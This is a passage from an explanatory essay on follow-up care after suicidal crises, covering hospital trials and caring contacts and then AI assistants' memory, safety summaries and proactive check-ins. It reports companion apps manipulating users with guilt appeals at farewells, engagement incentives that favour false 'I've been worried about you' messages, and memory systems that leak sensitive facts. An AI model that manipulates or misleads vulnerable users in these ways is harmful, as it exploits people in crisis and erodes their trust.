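The odds fell by 43% after statistical adjustment, which reviews often describe as a 43% reduction. The share of patients with this outcome fell by 27%, though NIMH's *Emergency Department Intervention Reduces Adult Suicide Risk* gives the decrease as 30%. Only nine of the 546 patients counted had died, and the rest had made hospital visits. A suicidal person who goes to hospital may be following the safety plan, so fewer visits don't always mean fewer crises. In both studies, the hospitals gave the better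 care later than the usual care, so other changes over those years might have affected the results.

### The World Health Organization's trial

The World Health Organization ran a randomised trial of follow-up with 1,867 people who had attempted suicide in Brazil, India, Sri Lanka, Iran and China. McCabe, Garside and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of brief psychological interventions for suicidal presentations*, rate its risk of bias as low. Half the patients had usual care alone. The other half also had a one-hour session about suicidal behaviour and where to find help, then nine telephone calls or visits over 18 months. Five of these came in the first 11 weeks, when repeat attempts are most common.

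Fleischmann, Bertolote and colleagues reported in 2008 that 18 people in the usual-care group (2.2%) had died by suicide after 18 months, compared with two (0.2%) in the follow-up group. That is a large difference for an hour's conversation and nine short contacts. But the rates of repeat attempts, which the researchers published in 2010, were almost identical, at 7.5% with usual care and 7.6% with follow-up.

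It is hard to explain why follow-up would prevent nine deaths in ten but no attempts. People who had regular contact may have been more willing to report an attempt, which would hide a real reduction. They may also have called for help sooner after an attempt. There were only 20 deaths, so chance could have exaggerated the difference too.

This table compares the absolute results of the four studies. The last column assumes that the extra care caused the whole difference.

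| Study | Outcome | Usual care | With the extra care | Patients treated for one fewer case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' hospitals | Suicidal behaviour within 6 months | 5.3% | 3.0% | 44 |
| ED-SAFE | Suicide attempt within a year | 22.9% | 18.3% | 22 |
| ED-SAFE 2 | Suicide or suicide-related visit within 6 months | 21.0% | 15.3% | 18 |
| World Health Organization | Death by suicide within 18 months | 2.2% | 0.2% | 50 |

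These numbers apply only to people whose risk is similar to that of the patients in each study. With a relative risk of 0.57, staff would have to follow up about 12 people to prevent one case of suicidal behaviour in a group where 20% would otherwise show it, and about 233 in a group where 1% would. People who mention suicide to a chatbot probably include some at each level of risk, and most have not just left a hospital.

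### Calls that people don't answer

SAFETEL was a pilot trial in four Scottish hospitals to find out whether hospitals could offer follow-up calls and patients would accept them. O'Connor and colleagues randomly assigned 80 patients to usual care plus a safety plan and up to five weekly calls, and 40 to usual care alone. Over six months, the rate of return to hospital after self-harm was 1.10 times as high in the group with the plan and calls. The trial was too small to test whether the calls work. The uncertainty range was 0.48 to 2.50, so the plan and calls could have halved the rate or more than doubled it.

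All but two of the 80 patients made a plan, and 59% of those who made one said they later used it. Almost half changed their plan during the calls, most often the parts about distracting themselves and whom to contact. This suggests that a plan written in hospital doesn't always suit life at home.

But only 41% of the patients took all five calls, and 17.5% took none. Those who took none were more likely to be male and unemployed. A service that stops trying after a few missed calls may therefore lose some of the people who are hardest to reach in other ways.

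Crisis lines also make follow-up calls. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2018), in *Follow-Up with Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, studied 550 people whom counsellors at six American centres called back after a crisis. Of those who agreed to an interview some weeks later, 79.6% said the calls had stopped them from killing themselves. The study had no comparison group, and people who found the calls useless may have been less willing to give an interview. The result is good evidence that many callers value follow-up, but weaker evidence about how many attempts it prevents.

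### Letters, postcards and texts

Caring contacts are much simpler than telephone calls: they are brief, supportive messages that ask for nothing in return. The Californian psychiatrist Jerome Motto began testing them in the 1970s, partly because letters he received during the Second World War had helped him feel remembered, according to National Elf Service's *Brief interventions after suicide attempts*. A typical letter read, "We hope things are going well for you."

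In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention*, Motto and Bostrom (2001) studied 843 patients who had refused or abandoned treatment after leaving hospital. The researchers wrote to a randomly chosen group at least four times a year for five years and did not contact the others. The group that received letters had a significantly lower suicide rate in the first two years. The difference then narrowed and had disappeared by the fourteenth year.

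Caring contacts are one of the few measures against suicide that have reduced deaths in a randomised trial, according to Skopp, Smolenski and colleagues in *Caring contacts for suicide prevention*. But later trials have produced mixed results. Milner and colleagues (2015), in *Letters, Green Cards, Telephone Calls and Postcards*, combined 12 trials of brief contact. The odds that a person would harm themselves again were 13% lower with contact, but this difference could be due to chance. The number of episodes of self-harm per person fell by about a third. Brief contact may therefore help people who repeatedly harm themselves to do so less often, even if it stops few people completely.

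A trial with American soldiers and marines tested caring contacts by text message. It found no significant effect on either primary outcome, current suicidal thoughts or suicide-risk incidents, according to Penn State. However, participants who received the texts were less likely to report any suicidal thoughts or an attempt during the year. Washington University in St. Louis' *Caring Contacts to Prevent Youth Suicide after an Emergency Department Visit* reports that the odds were 44% and 48% lower, respectively. Researchers choose primary outcomes in advance because a trial that measures many things will often find a difference in one of them by chance. The lower odds of an attempt are therefore a good reason for another trial, but not proof that the texts prevented attempts.

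Penn State adds that in some other studies, people who received caring contacts had more repeat self-harm or worse symptoms than the comparison group. Some of those results may also be due to chance, but a message can do harm. It may remind someone of the crisis, or seem insincere if the sender doesn't respond to a desperate reply.

The newest meta-analysis, by Homan and colleagues (2026), covers 36 trials of brief help for adults after a suicide attempt. Repeat attempts fell, and some of the benefit lasted after treatment ended. According to the National Elf Service's review of the paper, the evidence was strongest for short courses of talking therapy. Trials of remote contact, such as letters and calls, were too few and too varied to support a firm conclusion. Results for young people are less consistent. Of the 24 studies Howe and colleagues found, only eight linked brief help after an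 attempt to a reduction in suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

### What does the work?

Follow-up usually combines a safety plan, a series of calls, a sense that somebody cares and a route into treatment. A trial could separate the effects of the plan and the calls by randomly assigning people to the plan, the calls, both or neither. If people given both did better than people given only the plan, the calls would be the reason.

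Such a trial would need about 5,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the calls' effect. This assumes that 5.3% of patients would show suicidal behaviour without help, and that the calls account for half of the reduction seen in the veterans' hospitals. No trial described here came close to that size, so the evidence about each part comes from less direct comparisons.

Bryan, Mintz and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 97 suicidal US soldiers to write a crisis response plan, which is similar to a safety plan, or to agree to a no-suicide contract. An estimated 5% of the soldiers with a plan attempted suicide within six months, compared with 19% of those with a contract. This suggests that a plan can help without a programme of follow-up calls, but only eight soldiers attempted suicide. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations*,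 a 2026 review, concludes that safety plans generally seem to work better with follow-up calls or other continuing care.

McCabe and colleagues report that in the first ED-SAFE study, only 37% of patients received the safety plan, whereas 61% completed at least one call. The plan can't have helped people who never received it, so the calls may have helped more than the plan did. Calls can also reveal a new crisis. In SAFETEL, patients told the researchers about 29 of the 40 serious incidents recorded during the calling period, usually in a weekly call. Without those conversations, the researchers might have learned of the incidents much later, from hospital records.

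Motto's letters offered no plan and no therapy, so neither can explain the fall in suicides. Some people who have received caring contacts describe a sense that somebody cares. One wrote, "I felt like my life matters", Washington University in St. Louis reports. Patients in SAFETEL told interviewers that it helped to know someone was available. But 23 of the 24 interviewed had taken at least three calls, so the interviews provide little evidence about people who found the calls unwelcome.

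In the veterans' study, patients who received the plan and calls were more likely to attend an appointment, and treatment may have prevented some attempts. This can't easily explain Motto's result, because those patients had already turned treatment down. Homan and colleagues found no clear effect on attendance across six studies, so follow-up doesn't reliably lead to treatment.

The results for a Swiss therapy for people who have attempted suicide differed depending on what it was compared with. Patients tell their story in three sessions, agree on safety strategies with the therapist, and then receive six personal letters over two years. In a Swiss trial with 120 patients, the therapy greatly reduced repeat attempts compared with a single clinical interview and usual care. When Arvilommi and colleagues compared it with crisis counselling in Finland, they found no significant difference.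 One explanation is that both groups of Finnish patients received skilled human attention, and that such attention matters more than the particular method.

Newer trials separate some of these components. Radin, Shaw and colleagues designed a trial comparing support calls with caring texts that patients can answer. Both groups also receive a safety plan, so any difference between the groups should come from the type of contact.

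AFSP's *Effectiveness of Two-Way Caring Texts vs One-Way Caring Texts vs Usual Care* describes a trial for 894 adults and teenagers, run with a state crisis line. One group receives texts and can write back to a person, another receives one-way texts, and a third receives usual care. The researchers expect two-way texts to work better but need more resources. If one-way texts work equally well, services could reach far more people with the same staff.

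Neither trial tests whether the sender has to be human. To test that, researchers would have to send identical messages to two groups, telling one group that the messages came from a named counsellor and the other that they came from software. Nobody appears to have published such a trial with suicidal people.

### When software sends the message or holds the plan

Some services already automate part of follow-up. Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio automatically texts young patients for four months, starting the day after they leave hospital. More than 1,700 patients have completed the programme. The hospital's *Youth Most at Risk for Suicide Feel Supported by "Caring Contacts"* reports that 88% of those who answered a survey felt moderately to very supported, and 86% would have liked to keep receiving messages.

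Most of the young people who answered clearly didn't find the automated messages unwelcome. But the hospital had no comparison group, and satisfaction is a poor measure of whether the messages reduced suicide attempts. The patients also knew the hospital, whose staff had cared for them, and might feel differently about a similar message from an unfamiliar company.

A French trial planned texts that come closer to a check-in. According to its protocol, *SIAM (Suicide intervention assisted by messages)*, adults who had harmed themselves would receive a message two days after leaving hospital, again after one and two weeks, and then monthly. Each message would ask how they were and remind them where to find help. The main measure is how many people in each group attempt suicide again within six months, which makes the trial a much better test than a satisfaction survey.

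Barrigón, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Digital Safety Plan Activation on Subsequent Emergency Departments Visits*, studied a safety plan in a phone app called MeMind. At two hospitals in Madrid, 78 suicidal patients each spent 30 to 40 minutes with a psychiatrist, who explained the study and helped them fill in the plan. The researchers asked them to press a button to open the plan whenever they were in crisis. Over the next year, 31 patients did so at least once, and 24 of the 78 returned to an emergency department because they were suicidal.

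Patients who opened the plan returned to hospital at half the rate of those who didn't (hazard ratio 0.50, confidence interval 0.34 to 0.73). But all 78 patients had the plan and decided for themselves whether to open it. Those who did may have been more hopeful, better organised or less severely ill at the moment of crisis, and any of these could have kept them from returning. The two groups were similar in age and suicidal thoughts at the start, which rules out those explanations but not the others.

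The confidence interval also looks too narrow for a study in which only 24 people returned. One comparison between patients who did and did not open the plan counts 415 emergency visits, although the paper reports 69 returns elsewhere. The researchers seem to have analysed repeated app records from the same people, which contain less information than the same number of records from different people. The study shows that some people will open a digital plan in a crisis, but it can't show that opening one halves the risk of a return to hospital.

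Its records of how people used the plan are more informative. Patients least often opened the sections on making their surroundings safer and on reasons to live, which were at the bottom of the screen. Moving these sections up would be easy, and making the home safer may matter more than finding another distraction.

Patients also used the plan less over time, with around 90% of openings in the first four months, while returns to hospital continued for most of the year. A psychiatrist had helped each patient write the plan, but nobody in the study was assigned to call in the sixth month and ask whether it still fitted their life.

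## Can an assistant with memory check in safely?

A chat product that stores notes and schedules messages could ask someone, six months after a crisis, whether their safety plan still fits. To do that, it must be able to reply more cautiously when a person returns and to contact the person first, two abilities that are easy to confuse. ChatGPT already does the first to some extent. No general-purpose assistant, companion app or mental health app appears to have announced check-ins after a suicidal crisis, and nobody appears to have published a trial of them.

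### Notes about earlier danger

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which are temporary notes about earlier signs of risk. A model OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They are separate from the ordinary memory that ChatGPT uses to personalize replies.

Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much of the past to include and how long the model should use the summary. The announcement doesn't specify the time limit or whether users can read, correct or delete a summary about themselves.

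OpenAI tested the changes on deliberately difficult cases in which the danger became clear only gradually. In long single chats about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%. That gain reflects better use of the current conversation, since there was no other chat to summarise. In tests across several chats, safe responses improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model.

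OpenAI published no starting rates, so we can't tell how good the model became. A 39% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 28%, or from 70% to 97%. But no model can give a safe response more than 100% of the time, which puts a ceiling on the earlier performance:

highest possible starting rate = 100% ÷ 1.50 ≈ 67% in long chats, and 100% ÷ 1.39 ≈ 72% across chats

Before the changes, then, ChatGPT failed at least a third of the long-chat tests and 28% of the tests across chats. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the failure rates were even higher. Ordinary conversations are easier than these tests, so the rates don't apply to everyone who mentions suicide.

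OpenAI also rated the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality average could mean that about two thirds of the summaries had a small fault, if all scored 4 or 5, or that about one in six was badly wrong, if all scored 5 or 1.

*Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) provides one rough outside comparison. The team used an openly available model to extract facts about people from their chat histories. Two team members checked 244 of these facts and judged 83.6% faithful to the chats. The model was older than OpenAI's and was used for a different task, but the result suggests that errors in model-written notes are not rare.

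A wrong note can cause harm by making ChatGPT too cautious or not cautious enough. If the note attributes a sister's suicide attempt to the user, ChatGPT may treat an ordinary question as a sign of danger. If it reduces a stated plan to "some dark thoughts", ChatGPT may later respond with too little concern. A misreading in one chat normally ends with that chat, but an error in a summary can affect every conversation until the summary expires, and users can't correct a note they don't know about.

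### The car and the dog, with a summary

The man who lost his job might not have a safety summary by day four, because he didn't mention suicide on the first evening and OpenAI intends the summaries for rare, high-risk situations. If the model wrote one anyway, a good summary would record that he had lost his job after eleven years, hadn't told his brother and felt hopeless. It would also record that he hadn't mentioned suicide, so that a later reply didn't assume he had.

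OpenAI lists de-escalating, withholding details and redirecting the user as possible responses to such context. Withholding details would be pointless here, because there is nothing dangerous about the paperwork for a car. The summary is more useful as a reason to ask a question:

> For the car, you'll need to sign the title over to your brother and register the change with your state. For the dog, you can update the microchip record and tell your vet. When we talked a few days ago, you'd lost your job and couldn't see things getting better, so I'd like to ask you directly: are you having any thoughts of ending your life?

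The reply starts with the help he asked for, so he doesn't have to answer a question to get it. The assistant also explains why it is asking, which is less unsettling than asking without a reason. If he writes that he just can't afford the car and the dog any more, the assistant can ask how he plans to explain that to his brother. He will have to tell his brother something, and that may be the easiest way to start the conversation he has been avoiding.

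Most people in his position would probably answer no, but an unnecessary question only makes them feel awkward for a moment. The same summary would be poor grounds for sending an alert.

### When memory does harm

Suicidal risk changes over time, but a stored note records only how someone was when it was written. A man who got through a terrible week might return a month later for help with a job application and find the replies guarded. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), an audit of Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot, used a language model to judge which conversations to flag for risk. It instructed the model that false positives are "deeply harmful", because a flag is jarring and distressing for someone who isn't suicidal, but also that a person may deny or play down a real danger.

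An expiry date protects people from an outdated label, but it can also remove a warning too early. In the hospital research on repeat attempts, about three quarters happened more than a month after discharge, when a summary kept for only a month would have expired. Min and colleagues dated each memory in their test system so that the assistant could account for the time that had passed. A product could likewise treat an old note only as a reason to ask how the person is now, never as evidence of their current state.

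Memory can also reveal sensitive facts about a person to others. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduces MemJoin, a benchmark of 288 invented cases in which the clues to a sensitive fact are scattered across separate sessions. All six memory systems tested let the answering model combine these clues. Checking each session for sensitive statements doesn't prevent this, because no single session contains the secret.

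An assistant has to make the same kind of connection to see why the question about the car and the dog might matter. But on a shared tablet, the man's brother might ask about dog food and get a reply that mentions the job loss. The assistant should therefore use a safety summary to help decide what to ask, but keep it out of answers to unrelated questions. The product should also make it easy to lock the app, though neither precaution helps someone whose partner knows the password.

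Saltz and Leibowicz warn that memory can sustain delusions from one conversation to the next. Suppose someone writes that the neighbours are sending coded messages through the wall. If the product stores "the user's neighbours send coded messages", the assistant starts the next chat with the delusion recorded as fact. "The user believes that the neighbours send coded messages" is safer because it doesn't present the belief as true. Even this wording can do harm if the assistant keeps bringing the subject up.

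Ordinary personal memories may lower a model's caution, too, so a product that remembers more about its users isn't automatically safer for them. A stored note that someone writes crime novels makes a question about self-harm look like research, which it may be. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) proposes a safeguard in which one model picks out the memories that could weaken the assistant's caution and another writes a short reminder about them before the assistant replies. The risk is a good reason to keep safety notes apart from general memory.

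Forgetting also harms people. An assistant that can't see a past suicide attempt lacks the best available indicator of future risk. People may have to retell a painful story each time they open a chat. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, users whose chatbot kept forgetting experiences that mattered to them took on the emotional labour of remembering for it. When someone confides only in an assistant, as NPR reported Sophie Rottenberg did, no friend or doctor can supply the history the assistant has lost.

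### Remembering without following up

Research on risk that builds up over time has mostly looked within single conversations. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), for example, examined 6,237 chatbot replies in 705 conversations and found that risk factors tended to recur from one reply to the next. This finding helps to detect when a conversation is going wrong, but not when a person's situation is getting worse over a week.

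Min and colleagues ran the most relevant multi-session test. They collected at least six months of donated conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini from each of 22 people, and used them to build 1,584 simulated users who varied in tone and knowledge of health. Each simulated user had 60 sessions with an assistant whose memory resembled that of a commercial chatbot.

Halfway through, the researchers inserted a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. In one version the user never mentioned it again, and in another the user came back to it up to three times. A control version had no crisis. In total, the researchers ran 14,256 simulations.

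The assistant rarely gave advice that clinicians would consider harmful or unhelpful. Its main fault was omitting support they expected. After a suicidal crisis, this happened in 59% of the sessions scored, but in 31% when the user brought the crisis up again. Most often, the assistant failed to follow up or help plan the next steps. It had the crisis in its memory, but it seems to have relied on the user to raise the subject.

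The assistant also timed its advice worse after a crisis. Min and colleagues called advice premature if it pushed longer-term steps the person hadn't asked for while they still needed immediate support. Across all three kinds of crisis, 7.4% of the assistant's advice was premature, compared with 2.3% in calm stretches of the same conversations. For suicidal crises alone, the difference was smaller (6.5% versus 3.2%).

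Advice was most often premature when simulated users weren't getting better. When a user returned to a suicidal crisis and then withdrew from the conversation, 16.2% of the advice was premature, compared with 7.0% when the user was clearly recovering. A check-in would probably have the same problem. A cheerful question about finding a therapist may suit someone who is recovering but feel like pressure to someone who has barely got out of bed.

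The study tested one open model, Gemma 4, with simulated users and AI judges, so the percentages may not apply to ChatGPT or Claude. The researchers did not measure anyone's wellbeing. They caution against concluding that assistants should intervene more by default, and treat check-ins as an open question. A check-in might reduce the risk of a relapse or be an unwanted reminder of the crisis.

### Assistants that make contact first

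The technology for a check-in is now commercially available. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that OpenAI gives every Dot, its AI agent, a browser and a computer in the cloud, and that users can link it to over 4,000 apps. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that ChatGPT Plus subscribers pay nothing extra for Dots.

Meta launched a rival, Muse, for adults in the United States in September. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reported that people can message Muse through its own app or WhatsApp, and that it can send email, fill in forms and keep working towards a goal without further instructions.

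The companies advertise these agents for schedules, travel and shopping, not for crises. But CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, likening the product to "an AI helper that always has your back". Someone who hears that and then confides in a Dot could reasonably expect it to notice if they go quiet.

An agent would also change the invented case, because on day four the man could ask it to transfer the car instead of asking how to do it. With his approval, it might fill in the form and email his brother that evening. If he is putting his affairs in order, the agent has removed several days of errands during which someone might have asked what was going on. But the email might also prompt his brother to call him.

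On the ninth night, an agent connected to the man's email might be able to find his brother's address, which the ordinary assistant didn't have, but that doesn't mean it should write to the brother. The man connected his email to save time on errands, and his brother might not realise that software had sent a message from the man's account.

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, which let users set their preferences for what a Dot may do, and a separate check before it acts. In principle, someone could write a rule while they are well, such as "if I tell you I'm suicidal, text my brother". OpenAI does not appear to have tested such rules or promised that a Dot would carry them out, so nobody should rely on one until it does.

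### When nobody answers

A check-in that asks a question can go unanswered, and the product must then either act on the silence or do nothing. Suppose the man's assistant could send messages on the ninth night. At half past one, after nearly half an hour of silence, it asks whether he is safe, and by two o'clock he hasn't replied.

How much the silence reveals depends on how often safe people would also fail to answer. Let *p* be the chance that he was in danger before the check-in, *d* the chance that someone in danger stays silent, and *s* the chance that someone safe stays silent:

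chance of danger after silence = (*p* × *d*) ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *s*)

The table uses invented numbers. It assumes that one in ten people who write what he wrote are in immediate danger, and that 90% of people in danger wouldn't answer.

| When the check-in arrives | Safe people who don't answer | Chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|
| In the middle of the night | 80% | 11% |
| At midday, unannounced | 50% | 17% |
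| At a time the person chose, with a one-tap reply | 10% | 50% |

At two in the morning, his silence raises the estimate only from 10% to 11%, because most safe people would be asleep. If the company was unwilling to send an alert before the check-in, the silence gives it almost no new reason to send one, since nearly all the evidence still comes from his original message.

An agreed time makes silence much more informative, but the last row may be too optimistic, because people also go silent when they lose their phones, change jobs or get tired of being asked. In the Scottish trial of follow-up calls, 17.5% of patients took none of the calls, although they had agreed to take part and a person was calling them.

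The number of unanswered check-ins would also be hard to manage. If a company sent one check-in to each of the roughly 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate and half didn't answer, it would have 600,000 people to follow up with each week, far more than any crisis service could handle.

Doing nothing about an unanswered check-in is defensible only if the person knew in advance that nothing would happen. Otherwise the check-in repeats the problem of the false handoff, because a question like "are you safe?" suggests that somebody is waiting for the answer. A person who chooses not to reply may even be hoping that silence will bring help.

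Caring contacts avoid this difficulty because they don't require a reply. Motto's patients didn't have to answer his letters, so nobody had to interpret their silence. A company that can't act on silence could send similar messages, with a crisis number and an invitation to write back. They would be less useful than check-ins for detecting danger, but would give users a more accurate idea of what the company can do.

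Answers can also mislead, because someone who wants to be left alone can tap "I'm fine". Min and colleagues included simulated users who insisted they were well while showing signs of distress. After suicidal crises, the assistant almost never pushed these users towards longer-term steps too early, which suggests it didn't simply take them at their word. But it had several sentences in which to notice signs of distress, and a single tap contains none.

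### Who benefits from the message?

A check-in after a crisis may reach people when they are most likely to become attached to the sender. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of relational risks in AI companionship, participants expressed dependency after telling the chatbot about their problems and receiving support. One felt sad about confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". A daily check-in might comfort this person, or it might make it easier to go without other people.

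The wider evidence on dependence is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies that associate heavy use of AI companions with loneliness, emotional dependence and less contact with people, but also studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness or had no measurable effect on dependence. Lonely people may be more likely to use companions heavily, so the association doesn't prove that companions cause loneliness. Some people do come to rely on them, though. One user in the study of teenagers described a panic attack after waking to find the site down.

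Companies also have a commercial reason to send messages. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found that popular companion apps responded to 37% of 1,200 real farewells with an emotional tactic, such as a guilt appeal or a hint that the user would miss something. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one participant suspected that a companion's unprompted messages were partly the platform "trying to nudge me into chatting".

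Both studies concern companion apps. A general assistant may behave better, but the incentive is similar. If a company judges check-ins by how many people open the app, its staff or its software will gradually shift toward messages that get people to open it. "I've been worried about you" would probably do well on that measure. It is also untrue, because the model does nothing between requests.

A better measure would be how many people spoke to a friend, a relative or a professional after the message, even if they then used the product less. The company could also leave check-ins out of its engagement figures and never include offers or advertisements in them. The message could ask "Have you managed to tell your brother?", which directs the man towards someone who can visit him, rather than say "I'm always here for you", which draws him back to the chat.

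### An offer that a product could keep

A responsible check-in begins with an offer that the person can refuse. The offer has to make clear when the messages will come, when they will stop and what happens if the person doesn't reply. For a product with no staff on duty, the offer might read as follows.

> Would you like a message from me on Thursday at noon and another on Sunday? They'll be automatic, and they'll stop after that. No person will be waiting for your answer, and nothing else will happen if you don't reply. If you're in danger before then, please call or text 988, because I won't know.

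Telling the user "Nothing else will happen" removes the false hope that someone will come if they don't reply, though it sounds cold and some clinicians would want to soften it. The notification should say only something discreet, such as "Your Thursday message", because other people may see it on a locked screen.

If a product is going to do more when the person doesn't answer, the person also needs to agree to that. They could choose a friend who agrees to be contacted, and have the product send a second message after two hours and text the friend after four. Hikers make a similar arrangement when they tell someone what time to expect them back. It works because everyone knows the deadline and what to do when it passes. A plan like this would suit someone having a difficult month better than someone in immediate danger, for whom four hours is far too long.

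A human also needs to step in when the answer is alarming. If the man replies on Thursday that he still plans to end his life, the assistant can keep talking to him, but it should also be able to connect him, with his consent, to a counsellor who can ring him that day. Some crisis centres already make follow-up calls, so an AI company could fund more of these calls instead of building its own service. If the company can't arrange any human help, the assistant should send only messages that don't ask whether someone is safe.

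The schedule of check-ins should end, because an open-ended one turns help after a crisis into a permanent relationship with a product. Several messages in the first weeks would fit the period when repeat attempts are most common. In the last message, the assistant should say that it is the last and ask whom the person will talk to from now on. Anyone who wants more check-ins can ask for them. When the check-ins end, the company should delete the schedule and its record of the replies, unless the person chooses to keep them.

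Users can already set up a simple version of this arrangement with ChatGPT's Scheduled Tasks, which can deliver a message at a set time. OpenAI did not design the feature for suicidal crises, and there is no agreed plan for what happens if the user doesn't reply. But the user chooses the time and can cancel the message, which avoids some of the problems of a check-in that a company starts.

Large chatbot companies could test check-ins more quickly than hospitals can. If 1% of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate agreed to take part, OpenAI could recruit enough people in a week for a trial with two groups of 5,500. It could randomly assign them to receive automatic messages or none, although messages from software may have a smaller effect than a counsellor's calls and so need a larger trial. Learning what happened to participants afterwards would be difficult. The researchers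 would need permission to use health records or contact a relative, and they couldn't assume that a participant who stopped replying had recovered.

The best time to offer a check-in to the man who lost his job is probably the first evening, when he has just spent twenty minutes talking about the job and is calm enough to decide. The assistant could ask whether he'd like a message on Thursday about how to tell his brother. That doesn't require a classifier to detect suicidal thoughts he hasn't mentioned, and if he ignores the message, nobody has to decide what his silence means.
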